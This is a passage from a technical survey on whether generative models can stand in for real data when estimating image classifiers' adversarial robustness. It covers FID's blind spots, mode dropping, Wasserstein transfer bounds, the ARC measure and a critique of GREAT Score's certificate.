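Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these and four other diversity metrics on artificial data where the right answer was known. In one test, the real data had ten modes and the generator gave less and less weight to nine of them. The 2019 recall estimate failed, probably because a few samples from a mode are enough to keep that mode inside the balls. Coverage passed that test, but every metric failed when the generator replaced two separate modes with a single broad one. Dataset size also affected every metric.

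Räisä and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, though some can help compare two generators. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes new metrics in response, but *CADMA* (2026) warns that distance-based metrics can systematically overestimate recall. So an estimated recall of 95% does not justify setting the missing share in the formula above to 5%.

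### What FID leaves out

The most common score for image generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), doesn't estimate a missing share at all. To compute it, one passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the features from a late layer. With $m$ for the mean of the features and $C$ for their covariance matrix,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_{\mathrm{real}} - m_{\mathrm{gen}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_{\mathrm{real}} + C_{\mathrm{gen}} - 2(C_{\mathrm{real}}C_{\mathrm{gen}})^{1/2}\big).$$

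A generator can have an FID of 0, the best possible score, and still miss many real images. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the feature's means over real and generated images, plus the squared difference between its standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a standard Gaussian distribution over real images, while the generator produces only images where it equals −1 or +1, equally often. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the FID is 0, but 32% of real images have values below −1 or above +1, which the generator never produces.

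Omitting a small group of images has little effect on FID. If 5% of real images average one standard deviation away from the rest on one feature, a generator that omits them but reproduces the rest perfectly has an FID of about 0.003. A generator that covers every image but shifts that feature by 0.055 standard deviations would get the same score.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, used a more direct test. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. The generators included BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of the model that Zhang and colleagues used, and VQ-VAE-2, a type of VAE.

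| Training images, 256 × 256 | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.5 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.1 | 54.8% |
| VQ-VAE-2 copies of real photographs | 8.7 | 69.9% |

VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep, but its images trained a much better classifier. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images recognised no real validation photographs in four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). Strong latent truncation reduced that classifier's overall accuracy to 5.1%. Distorted images can also lower accuracy, so this test does not isolate the effect of missing images. It also cannot detect memorisation, because a generator that copied the training set would do as well as the real data. Ravuri and Vinyals note that FID has the same weakness.

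If the generator memorises its training images and the classifier was trained on the same set, measured adversarial risk will probably be too low. The classifier is then tested on images it has already seen, and classifiers usually do better on those than on new ones.

### Counting distinct images

A generator can also produce too little variety without copying anything. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many distinct images a GAN produces using the birthday paradox. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ images is quite likely to contain a duplicate. They drew batches of images, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

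A DCGAN, the type of GAN that Fawzi and colleagues used, produced a duplicate face in at least half of batches of about 400. This suggests it could produce roughly 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in its dataset. For a different GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates appeared at a batch size of 500 for aeroplanes and ships, but only 50 for automobiles and frogs. The same estimate gives about 2,500 distinct automobiles, compared with 6,000 in CIFAR-10. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the cause was low diversity rather than memorisation. The estimate assumes that the generator produces each image with roughly equal probability. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time would soon repeat it, however varied its other images were.

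### Projecting photographs onto modern GANs

GANs have improved greatly since then, and many researchers assume from their low FID that they capture the data manifold. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested this assumption by searching for the generator output closest to each training image, much as Defense-GAN does. For each image, they generated about 500 samples and ran 500 to 750 steps of gradient descent from the latent vector of the closest one. They repeated this about four times and kept the best result. Their GANs included StyleGAN-XL, which had an FID of 1.88 on CIFAR-10 and 1.94 on ImageNet.

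The search recovered the GANs' own outputs almost exactly. Reconstruction errors for training images were generally about ten times as large. The reconstruction of a bird photograph was typically a realistic picture of a different bird.

Reconstruction errors also failed to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A StyleGAN-XL trained on blue herons reconstructed many sports cars about as well as herons, usually by keeping the background and removing the car. It reconstructed plain-coloured images and some SVHN house numbers better than the herons it was trained on, partly because a plain or blurry image has little detail to get wrong. Even when Friedman and Weiss used LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features and meant to match human judgements of similarity, most of the GANs were worse than chance at detecting such images.

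### Could the search have failed?

The optimiser's success on generated images is good evidence that it was not generally too weak. This evidence is less conclusive for photographs, because a photograph might come from an unusual latent vector far from all 500 random samples. The measured errors are therefore upper bounds on the true distances to the generator's range.

Latent-space searches fail on some generators. Zhang and colleagues often could not reconstruct BigGAN's own images closely enough. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that searches in the latent space of the 15-layer Progressive GAN quickly became stuck in local minima.

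"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" made it easier to search for an input that reproduces a given image by removing the generator's first few layers and searching over the inputs to the remaining ones. The remaining layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce an image, neither can the whole generator. This method reconstructed generated images of churches almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real church photographs left out large human figures and the parallel lines of fences. Automatic labelling of 10,000 generated images, which involved no search, also found fewer pixels of people, cars and fences than in the training photographs. Because the two methods agree, the GAN probably does omit these objects.

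A GAN can miss a particular photograph, however, and still cover the mode it belongs to. It could generate many convincing herons, and so cover herons well as a group, without being able to reproduce the ripples in one photograph. Friedman and Weiss accept that modern GANs show little sign of mode dropping, but argue that they misrepresent almost every part of the distribution.

### Likelihoods with added noise

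The closest output is only one point, and two photographs at the same distance from the generator's range could have very different amounts of latent probability nearby. To take this into account, Friedman and Weiss added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the generator's output, which gives every image a density:

$$p(x) = \int \mathcal N\big(x;\, g(z),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\,\phi(z)\,dz.$$

They estimated the integral with annealed importance sampling, which gradually moves random latent vectors towards those most likely to have generated $x$. They set $\sigma^2$ to the average squared reconstruction error per pixel value on training images, the choice that maximises the likelihood of those images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher density.

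| Model | FID | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.88 | 7.27 |
| BigGAN-DiffAug | 8.7 | 6.68 |
| Glow (flow) | – | 3.35 |
| DDPM++ (diffusion) | 2.92 | 2.99 |

StyleGAN-XL had the best FID and the lowest likelihood. But most of its score follows directly from the reconstruction error. For StyleGAN-XL, $\sigma^2$ was 0.018 with pixel values between 0 and 1, and noise of that variance alone accounts for

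$$\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e \times 0.018) + 8 \approx 7.15$$

bits per dimension, where the 8 converts to a scale of 256 brightness levels. For BigGAN, with a variance of 0.008, the noise accounts for 6.56 of the 6.68 bits. The likelihoods therefore add little independent evidence to the projection results. The comparison also favours Glow and DDPM++, which can be more precise about some pixels than others, while the noise added to the GANs is the same everywhere.

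The heron GAN also gave SVHN images a higher density than held-out herons, much like the flows discussed earlier.

### Starting a search from a different image

The same variances give the typical distance between a photograph and the closest output found. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the $\ell_2$ distance is about $\sqrt{3072 \times 0.018} \approx 7.4$ for StyleGAN-XL and 5.0 for BigGAN. Both are well above 3, the largest perturbation in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

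A latent search meant to start from a photograph may therefore start from a different image. If it starts at distance 7.4 from the photograph and finds an error within 1 of its starting point, that error is between 6.4 and 8.4 from the photograph. Neither finding such an error nor failing to find one would show whether the classifier is robust within distance 3 of the photograph.

The starting image may not belong to the photograph's class. Training the generator on a single class reduces this risk, but a generator trained on several can lose the object that gave the photograph its label. The accuracy that Lin and colleagues report on OM-ImageNet therefore depends on how well StyleGAN's versions of the photographs preserved those objects.

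Fawzi and colleagues started from generated images, which avoids the problem of real inputs that the generator can't reproduce but measures robustness only on the proxy. A flow doesn't have this problem because it is invertible. A study that uses a GAN should report the distance between each photograph and its starting image alongside the attack results.

### Which generators covered CIFAR-10 best

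Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, compared several generators trained only on CIFAR-10, including DDPM, a diffusion model, and VDVAE, a VAE with many layers. They drew 10,000 images from each generator, matched each image to its nearest real image in Inception's feature space, and counted how many different real images were matched. They also trained classifiers on a mixture of real and generated images and measured their accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255.

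| Generator | FID | Training images matched | Test images matched | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 34.2% | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 50.2% | 48.3% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 60.7% |

Even a perfect generator would be expected to match at most about 63% of 10,000 test images, because some of its 10,000 samples would share a neighbour. DDPM's 49% therefore does not mean that it misses half of the test set.

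DDPM matched slightly more test images than StyleGAN2, while StyleGAN2 matched slightly more training images, which Gowal and colleagues interpret as slight memorisation. Coverage differs by only about one percentage point, and they warn that distances between Inception features are inaccurate. The difference in robust accuracy is clearer, at 2.6 points in favour of the model with the worse FID.

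### Rare inputs in diffusion models

Diffusion models still have trouble generating rare inputs. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which many classes have few training examples. Precision was 0.70, but recall was only 0.15 and coverage 0.27. The absolute values of these metrics are unreliable, but the gap between precision and the other two suggests that the model produced plausible images of only a few kinds. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that a standard diffusion model's images of rare classes cluster around the training images.

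Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation. Their theory treats a trained diffusion model as a sum of small bumps, one centred on each training image. The model produces new images where the bumps overlap and can only reproduce training images elsewhere. The important quantity is the expected number of training images in a ball around $x$, $n\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$, where $n$ is the total number of training images and $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ is the probability of the ball. In very high dimensions, this number is either huge or practically zero, so the theory predicts a sharp boundary between new images and copies.

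In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the change was gradual, and the model produced a mix of copies and new images. It copied isolated training images more often than others, and automobiles and trucks, which vary more in pixel space, more often than aeroplanes and ships. The GAN that Arora and Zhang tested also produced less variety for automobiles and trucks than for aeroplanes and ships, but it did not copy training images.

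Retaining a rare image does not mean that a model will generate it. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained diffusion models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus some from other datasets, including house numbers and coloured MNIST digits. Each added image appeared between 1 and 32 times in the training set. In 100,000 samples from each model, they found no near-copies of images included fewer than about eight times. If the model had reproduced its training frequencies, an image included four times would have appeared about 35 times in the samples.

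They then tested whether the model had retained these images by repeatedly feeding the denoising network its own output at a fixed noise level. An image counted as retained if it survived this process at a higher noise level than 95% of similar images outside the training set. By this test, the models had retained 88% of the MNIST digits that never appeared in the samples, but only 26% of the CIFAR-10 images. An adversarial-risk estimate based on random samples would miss all of these images, even though the network contains information about them.

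Images that appear many times in the training set are instead generated too often. In another experiment, the researchers repeated 64 CIFAR-10 images up to 800 times each, so that they made up about a fifth of the training set. A third of the generated images were copies of these 64, which left less probability for everything else.

Settings that improve individual images can reduce coverage. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied guidance, which pushes each image to fit its text prompt more closely. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, strong guidance worked best for one image per prompt, but moderate guidance worked best when the best of several images was kept. The paper also tested five models distilled from slower ones to generate images in fewer steps. The distilled models did better on one image per prompt in all 20 comparisons,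 but in 16 of them the originals overtook them within 256 images. A fast or strongly guided model may therefore be a poor stand-in for the data distribution even if its individual images look better.

Attempts to recover rare inputs have had mixed results. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) found that replacing Gaussian noise with noise that takes extreme values more often makes the model harder to train, which can cancel out the benefit. *Radial Tail Repair* (2026) instead corrects the samples after training and recovers much of the missing probability at the extremes of artificial 150-dimensional distributions. Rarity is harder to define for photographs, because a picture of an unusual pose or a rare species need not have extreme pixel values.

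## From robustness on generated data to robustness on real data

A generator can miss some real inputs and produce unrealistic ones, yet robustness measured on its outputs can still be close to robustness on real data if those outputs are close enough to real inputs on average. Two theorems show that the error is at most the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Both theorems apply to a classifier's average robustness, not its adversarial risk at a chosen perturbation size. For image generators, the Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate, and the available evidence suggests that it is often too large for the bound to be useful.

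### Extending the smoothness limit to real inputs

Write $P$ for the real distribution and $\mu$ for the proxy. A coupling $J$ is a way of pairing real inputs $x$ with generated inputs $\tilde x$ so that the first members of the pairs follow $P$ and the second members follow $\mu$. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap under the best pairing:

$$W(P,\mu) = \inf_J\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,\|x-\tilde x\|.$$

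The limit on robustness that Fawzi and colleagues derived from a generator's smoothness applies to generated images. They extended it to real ones by adding the Wasserstein distance. If $W(P,\mu)\le\delta$ and the modulus of continuity $\omega$ is concave, as $\omega(t)=Lt$ is, then every classifier satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) \;\le\; \omega\left(\sum_{i=1}^K \Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-a_i^2/2} - a_i\,\Phi(-a_i)\Big]\right) + \delta,$$

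where $a_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$ as before and $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier predicts class $i$ on a generated image.

The sum is the largest average latent distance to a change of prediction that the isoperimetric inequality allows. To add $\delta$, take a real image $x$ and its generated partner $\tilde x$. If the classifier gives them different labels, then $\tilde x$ itself is a change of prediction, at distance $\|x-\tilde x\|$ from $x$. If it gives them the same label, one can go from $x$ to $\tilde x$ and then on to the nearest input with a different prediction, which takes at most $\|x-\tilde x\| + r_{\mathrm{unc}}(\tilde x)$. Either way,

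$$r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) \le \|x-\tilde x\| + r_{\mathrm{unc}}(\tilde x).$$

Averaging over the best pairing turns the first term into $W(P,\mu)$. The second term is at most the average in-distribution robustness on the proxy, and the generator's smoothness limits that robustness.

With ten equally likely classes, the sum is 0.47, so average robustness on real images is at most $0.47L+\delta$. It is at most $0.80L+\delta$ with two classes and $0.28L+\delta$ with a thousand. Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler formula for equally likely classes, but with ten classes its bound is $1.57L+\delta$, where the coefficient of $L$ is more than three times as large.

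A poor generator makes this limit weaker but never false, because a larger $\delta$ only raises it. The limit can be weak even when $\delta$ is zero. It is 12.8 for the unconditional MNIST generator whose constant Zhang and colleagues estimated at 27.01, whereas the ordinary MNIST network that Gilmer and colleagues tested had errors only 1.3 away on average.

### The same argument for labelled data

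Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a two-sided version that uses true labels. They define a classifier's average robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier does not assign to the input's own class:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(f,P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{f(x')\ne y}\|x'-x\|\Big].$$

An input that the classifier already gets wrong contributes zero. The matching distance between distributions is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which pairs images only within a class and averages the results over the classes:

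$$W_c(P,\mu) = \sum_y p_y\, W(P_y,\mu_y).$$

Here $p_y$ is the frequency of class $y$, and $P_y$ and $\mu_y$ are the real and generated distributions for that class. If the class frequencies are the same in both, then for every classifier

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(f,\mu)-\mathrm{Rob}(f,P)\big| \le W_c(P,\mu).$$

The proof again uses the triangle inequality on paired images. Suppose $x$ is a real cat and $\tilde x$ is the generated cat paired with it. Let $x'$ be the closest point to $\tilde x$ that the classifier does not call a cat. Then $x'$ is also an error for $x$, since $x$ and $\tilde x$ have the same true label, and its distance from $x$ is at most $\|x-\tilde x\|+\|\tilde x-x'\|$. Averaging over pairs shows that real robustness exceeds proxy robustness by at most $W_c$. Swapping the real and generated images gives the same bound in the other direction.

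No better bound can hold for every pair of distributions and every classifier. To show this, Sehwag and colleagues move each real image part of the way to its nearest error, for example 30%, and keep its label. Average robustness then falls by exactly 30%, and the conditional Wasserstein distance between the original and moved images equals that drop. A generator is unlikely to do this in practice, because its inaccuracies would all have to shift images towards the errors of one particular classifier. The bound covers this worst case, so the actual difference in robustness between generated and real data may be much smaller. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training method always produces classifiers with a much smaller difference.

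They also checked the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each following a 128-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They trained a robust network on these data, then created proxies by changing the means and covariances. They found that average robustness always changed by less than the bound.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The theorem requires generated and real data to have the same class frequencies because pairing within classes does not account for differences in class proportions. Suppose a classifier's average robustness is 1 on class A and 0.2 on class B, and the generator reproduces both classes perfectly. If the generator produces them equally often, average robustness on generated data is 0.6. If 90% of real inputs belong to class A, average robustness on real data is 0.92, even though $W_c$ is zero. Measuring each class separately and weighting the results by the real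 frequencies removes this error.

The generated images must also have the right labels. If 1% of them are mislabelled, and each of those is at a distance of at least 10 from every real image of the labelled class, then $W_c$ is at least 0.1, however realistic the images are.

The guarantee covers average distance to the nearest error, whereas benchmarks usually report robust accuracy at one perturbation size. Suppose every generated image is 0.51 from its nearest error and every real image is 0.49 from its own. The averages differ by only 0.02, but at $\epsilon=0.5$ robust accuracy is 100% on generated data and 0% on real data. Average robustness is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, so the theorem bounds the difference between the two areas, but the curves can still differ greatly at any one point.

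A weaker statement about a single size is still possible. At most a share $W_c/t$ of the pairs can be more than $t$ apart, since otherwise their average gap would exceed $W_c$. If risk counts any prediction other than the original label as an error, then for any $t>0$,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}^{\epsilon}_P(f) \le \mathrm{AdvRisk}^{\epsilon+t}_\mu(f) + \frac{W_c(P,\mu)}{t}.$$

With $W_c=0.1$ and $t=0.5$, one would have to measure the proxy risk at a perturbation size 0.5 larger and then add 20 percentage points. Adding only 5 points at the same $t$ would require $W_c\le0.025$.

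Neither theorem transfers in-distribution robustness from generated to real data. In-distribution robustness depends on which inputs are possible, and a distribution can gain new possible inputs while barely changing in Wasserstein distance. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the generator is $g(z)=Lz$, the real clusters end at −1 and +1, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. With $L=1{,}000$, only 0.08% of samples fall in the gap between the clusters, so moving them all to the nearer cluster changes the distribution by less than 0.001 in Wasserstein distance. Yet these samples still lower average in-distribution robustness by about 1, as they did with a smaller $L$.

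This restricts the theorems' usefulness. One can estimate a single classifier's average unconstrained robustness from test photographs, without a generator. The theorems are more useful for limiting how robust any classifier can be, a bound that no set of photographs gives directly, and for predicting how well a classifier trained on generated images will do on real ones.

### Telling real from generated images under perturbation

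Sehwag and colleagues wanted to choose a generator with a small $W_c$, but estimating that distance from samples is generally hard. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one is easy to compute, but it barely differed between the generators they tested (9.34 for DDPM and 9.42 for StyleGAN). Even a perfect generator would not score zero, because new photographs would also be some distance from every photograph in the dataset.

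An ordinary discriminator also fails, because its accuracy is nearly perfect for all seven generators tested and so gives little information about which is closest to the real data. A ResNet-18 trained to tell generated images from CIFAR-10 photographs was right 98.3% of the time for DDPM and at least 99.6% of the time for six GANs.

Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an adversary perturb the images before the discriminator sees them. If a small perturbation is enough to make generated and real images indistinguishable, the two distributions must be close. Let $A(\epsilon)$ be the highest accuracy that any discriminator can reach on an equal mixture of real and generated images when the adversary may move each image by up to $\epsilon$. Their measure, ARC, is the area of this curve above chance:

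$$\mathrm{ARC}(P,\mu)=\int_0^\infty\Big(A(\epsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon.$$

They trained a separate ResNet-18 at each perturbation size to estimate it.

ARC is related to the conditional Wasserstein distance by

$$W_c(P,\mu) \ge 4\,\mathrm{ARC}(P,\mu).$$

To see why, pair the images as in the transfer theorem. When two partners are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint between them, where no discriminator can tell which was real. The discriminator can do better than chance only on the remaining pairs, so

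$$A(\epsilon)-\tfrac12 \le \tfrac12\Pr\big[\|x-\tilde x\|>2\epsilon\big].$$

Integrating the right-hand side over $\epsilon$ gives a quarter of the average gap. If every real image lies on one sphere and every generated image lies on a larger concentric sphere, with a gap of $s$ between them, the best discriminator is perfect until $\epsilon$ reaches $s/2$ and does no better than chance after that. ARC is then $s/4$, and the inequality becomes an equality.

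ARC can also be far below $W_c/4$. The discriminators do not see class labels, so a generator with perfect images and shuffled labels has an ARC of zero. The measured ARC is too low if a discriminator trains badly and too high if an attack misses a successful perturbation.

### Seven generators compared

To test whether ARC predicts transfer, Sehwag and colleagues drew a million images from each of seven generators trained on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set and used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, to measure its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255. The table adds the lower bound on $W_c$ that each ARC value implies.

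| Generator | FID | ARC | $W_c$ at least | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 4.36 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 4.76 | 39.6% |
| DiffAugment-CR-BigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 5.20 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 5.72 | 33.4% |
| DiffAugment-BigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 6.20 | 32.4% |

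ARC ranked all seven generative models in the right order. FID's rankings were off by 1.7 places on average. StyleGAN had the best FID but gave 8.1 points less robust accuracy than DDPM, and WGAN-ALP had the worst FID but came third in robust accuracy. StyleGAN still scored better than DDPM when FID was computed with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 instead of the usual ImageNet features.

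The test covered only seven generators on one dataset, and differences in labelling may have affected the result. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN generate images without class labels, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled the images with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. The other four generate images for a given class, but the images may not always match that class. When the researchers trained without adversarial perturbations, the three generators without class labels gave the highest accuracy on real images. StyleGAN came fourth, although it ranks second by ARC. Better labels could explain part of the three generators' advantage, and ARC cannot measure label quality.

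### How large is the error term?

StyleGAN's conditional Wasserstein distance is at least 1.28, but the table of ARC values does not give the norm or pixel scale. The norm cannot be $\ell_\infty$ with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, because an adversary with $\epsilon=0.5$ could then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The discriminator would have to guess, so ARC could not exceed $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, but six of the seven values in the table are higher.

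The unit is most likely one brightness level, or 1/255, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Sehwag and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.25/255 for the discriminators that scored individual images. The reported DDPM figure of 0.06 also fits, since that would be the area above chance if accuracy fell linearly from 98.3% with no perturbation to 50% at a quarter of a level.

On this reading, the theorem's error term for StyleGAN is at least 1.28 brightness levels, or 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.28 is not in the $\ell_2$ units that Zhang and colleagues used for perturbations of length 1 to 3.

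Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 88.4% at two levels and 67.3% at eight. If the attack's results are exact, the area under its curve is at least $2\times0.884+6\times0.673=5.8$ levels. An error of 1.28 levels would be about a fifth of that, and DDPM's 0.24 would be about 4%. If the true distances were this small, the guarantee would be informative for both generators.

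But ARC gives only a lower bound, and other evidence suggests much larger distances for GANs. A real image cannot be closer to the generated image it is paired with than to the nearest image the generator can produce, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from real images to the generator's range. The closest StyleGAN-XL outputs that Friedman and Weiss found were typically about 7.4 from CIFAR-10 photographs in the $\ell_2$ norm. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a difference of that size changes each by 0.134, or 34 brightness levels, and an uneven spread changes at least one value by more. For BigGAN, their figure was 5.0, which corresponds to 23 levels.

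If those searches found nearly the closest possible matches, the error term for these GANs is several times the size of the eight-level perturbations used in benchmarks, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about perturbations that small. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the searches may have missed closer outputs.

The question is open for diffusion models. A diffusion model run as a flow can produce any image, so the distance to its range is zero and this argument gives no bound. DDPM's low ARC is encouraging, but it could also mean that the discriminators trained badly, and in either case the inequality gives no upper bound on $W_c$. ARC can therefore show that a generator is too far from the data, but not that it is close enough.

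### Generated images in robust training

Generated images have had their greatest practical success in training. Sehwag and colleagues explain the trade-off by splitting a classifier's robustness on real data into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(f,P) \ge \mathrm{Rob}(f,S) - \text{generalisation gap} - \text{distribution shift}.$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between robustness on the generated training set $S$ and on new images from the same generator. It usually shrinks as $S$ grows. The shift is the difference between robustness on generated images and on real images, and $W_c$ bounds it. In the paper's main experiments, adding ten million DDPM images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised a wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%.

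The method is now standard. Huang and colleagues describe a recipe that uses 1 million to 50 million diffusion images for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues also followed this recipe for their 73.7% network. One network design reached 63.4% robust accuracy with 1 million images and 67.3% with 20 million, though the second network also trained for longer. A vision transformer reached 71.3% with 50 million. Huang and colleagues raised this to 72.0% by also training the classifier's internal features to match those of the diffusion model.

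Results on ImageNet have reversed since 2021. Sehwag and colleagues found that adding images from an improved DDPM lowered robust accuracy on 64 × 64 ImageNet from 27.2% to 24.5%. At full resolution, Huang and colleagues added 4 million images from a newer diffusion model, and a ConvNeXt network's robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% under perturbations of 4/255. They started from a network with strong pretraining, so better generators may not be the only reason for the reversal.

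These gains do not show that diffusion models are accurate enough to measure risk. In the comparison of seven generators, training on a million DDPM images produced a more robust classifier than training on the 50,000 real images (53.1% against 48.7%). Real images have no distribution shift, so the DDPM images gave better results because there were twenty times as many of them, despite any shift they introduced. When generated images are used to measure risk, adding more of them reduces the sampling error but not the shift.

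Training can also benefit from a deliberately biased sample of generated images. Sehwag and colleagues scored 6 million DDPM images by how easily a robust discriminator could identify them as generated, then split them into ten groups. Training on the hardest group to identify raised robust accuracy by up to 4 points compared with training on the easiest. Discarding easily identified images is sensible in training, but a test set filtered this way no longer follows the generator's distribution and isn't guaranteed to follow the real one.

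Image quality may not be the main reason that generated data help. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They found that a network trained with generated images needed only 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its accuracy, compared with 14 for one trained without them. They suggest that easier examples could account for this simpler representation. Testing a classifier on easier examples would make its measured risk too low, even if such examples are useful for training.

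## Scoring classifiers on generated samples

A generator can also serve as a source of test images. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) measures how confidently a classifier labels generated images and converts that confidence into a distance, which it presents as a guaranteed lower bound on average robustness. The guarantee fails for ordinary networks, because a classifier can be very confident about an image close to its decision boundary. The score still ranks robust classifiers in roughly the same order as attacks do. Li, Chen and Ho also attacked the same classifiers on real and generated images, and the results often differed by more than ten percentage points.

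### From confidence to distance

Let $s_k(x)$ be a classifier's confidence in class $k$, a number between 0 and 1. For an image whose correct class is $c$, the margin is the confidence in $c$ minus the highest confidence in any other class, or zero if the classifier is wrong:

$$M(x) = \max\Big\{s_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} s_k(x),\ 0\Big\}.$$

To compute the score, one picks a class at random, generates an image of that class and runs the classifier on it once. GREAT Score is the average margin over many such images, multiplied by a constant:

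$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[M(g(z))\big].$$

If a classifier is 70% confident in the correct class and 30% confident in the next most likely one, the margin is 0.4 and the image contributes 0.50 to the classifier's score. According to Li and colleagues, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below 0.50 can then change the prediction.

The generator supplies only the starting images, and the perturbed images can lie anywhere in pixel space. The score therefore estimates average unconstrained robustness on the proxy distribution, a quantity that the Wasserstein guarantee of Sehwag and colleagues extends to real data. Scoring requires no latent search, and in the paper's timings it was about 450 to 1,800 times faster per image than AutoAttack.

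### Why the margin is not a certificate

A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is A below 0.5 and B above it. A classifier that always gives the correct label with full confidence has a score of $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$. But no input is more than 0.5 from the boundary, so average robustness cannot exceed 0.5.

The same problem affects any network that ends in a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into confidences that add up to 1. Multiplying the raw outputs by 1,000 changes no prediction, so the distance to the nearest error stays the same. But it pushes nearly every confidence to 0 or 1, and the score rises to about 1.25 times the classifier's accuracy. Dividing the raw outputs by 1,000 brings the score close to zero.

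The proof starts from a valid rule. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the image, no perturbation shorter than $M(x)/L$ can reduce it to zero. The constant in GREAT Score corresponds to $L = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, which Li and colleagues take from a lemma about Gaussian noise. If a function $h$ has values between 0 and 1, its average over noise added to its input,

$$H(u) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[h(u+v)\big],$$

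has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80. They apply this to the margin as a function of the latent vector, $h(z) = M(g(z))$. The result is a correct statement about moving every latent vector by the same step $r$:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_z\big[M(g(z+r))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[M(g(z))\big]\Big| \le \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|r\|_2.$$

The proof then replaces $g(z+r)$ with $g(z)+\delta$, which moves the change from the latent vector to the image. The lemma does not justify this step, because the noise smooths the margin only over the latent space. The classifier's confidence can still fall from 1 to 0 within a tiny distance of any particular image.

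The argument also uses the same $\delta$ for every image, but an adversary can choose a different one for each. In the example with A and B, the adversary increases the inputs labelled A and decreases those labelled B, which no single shift can do.

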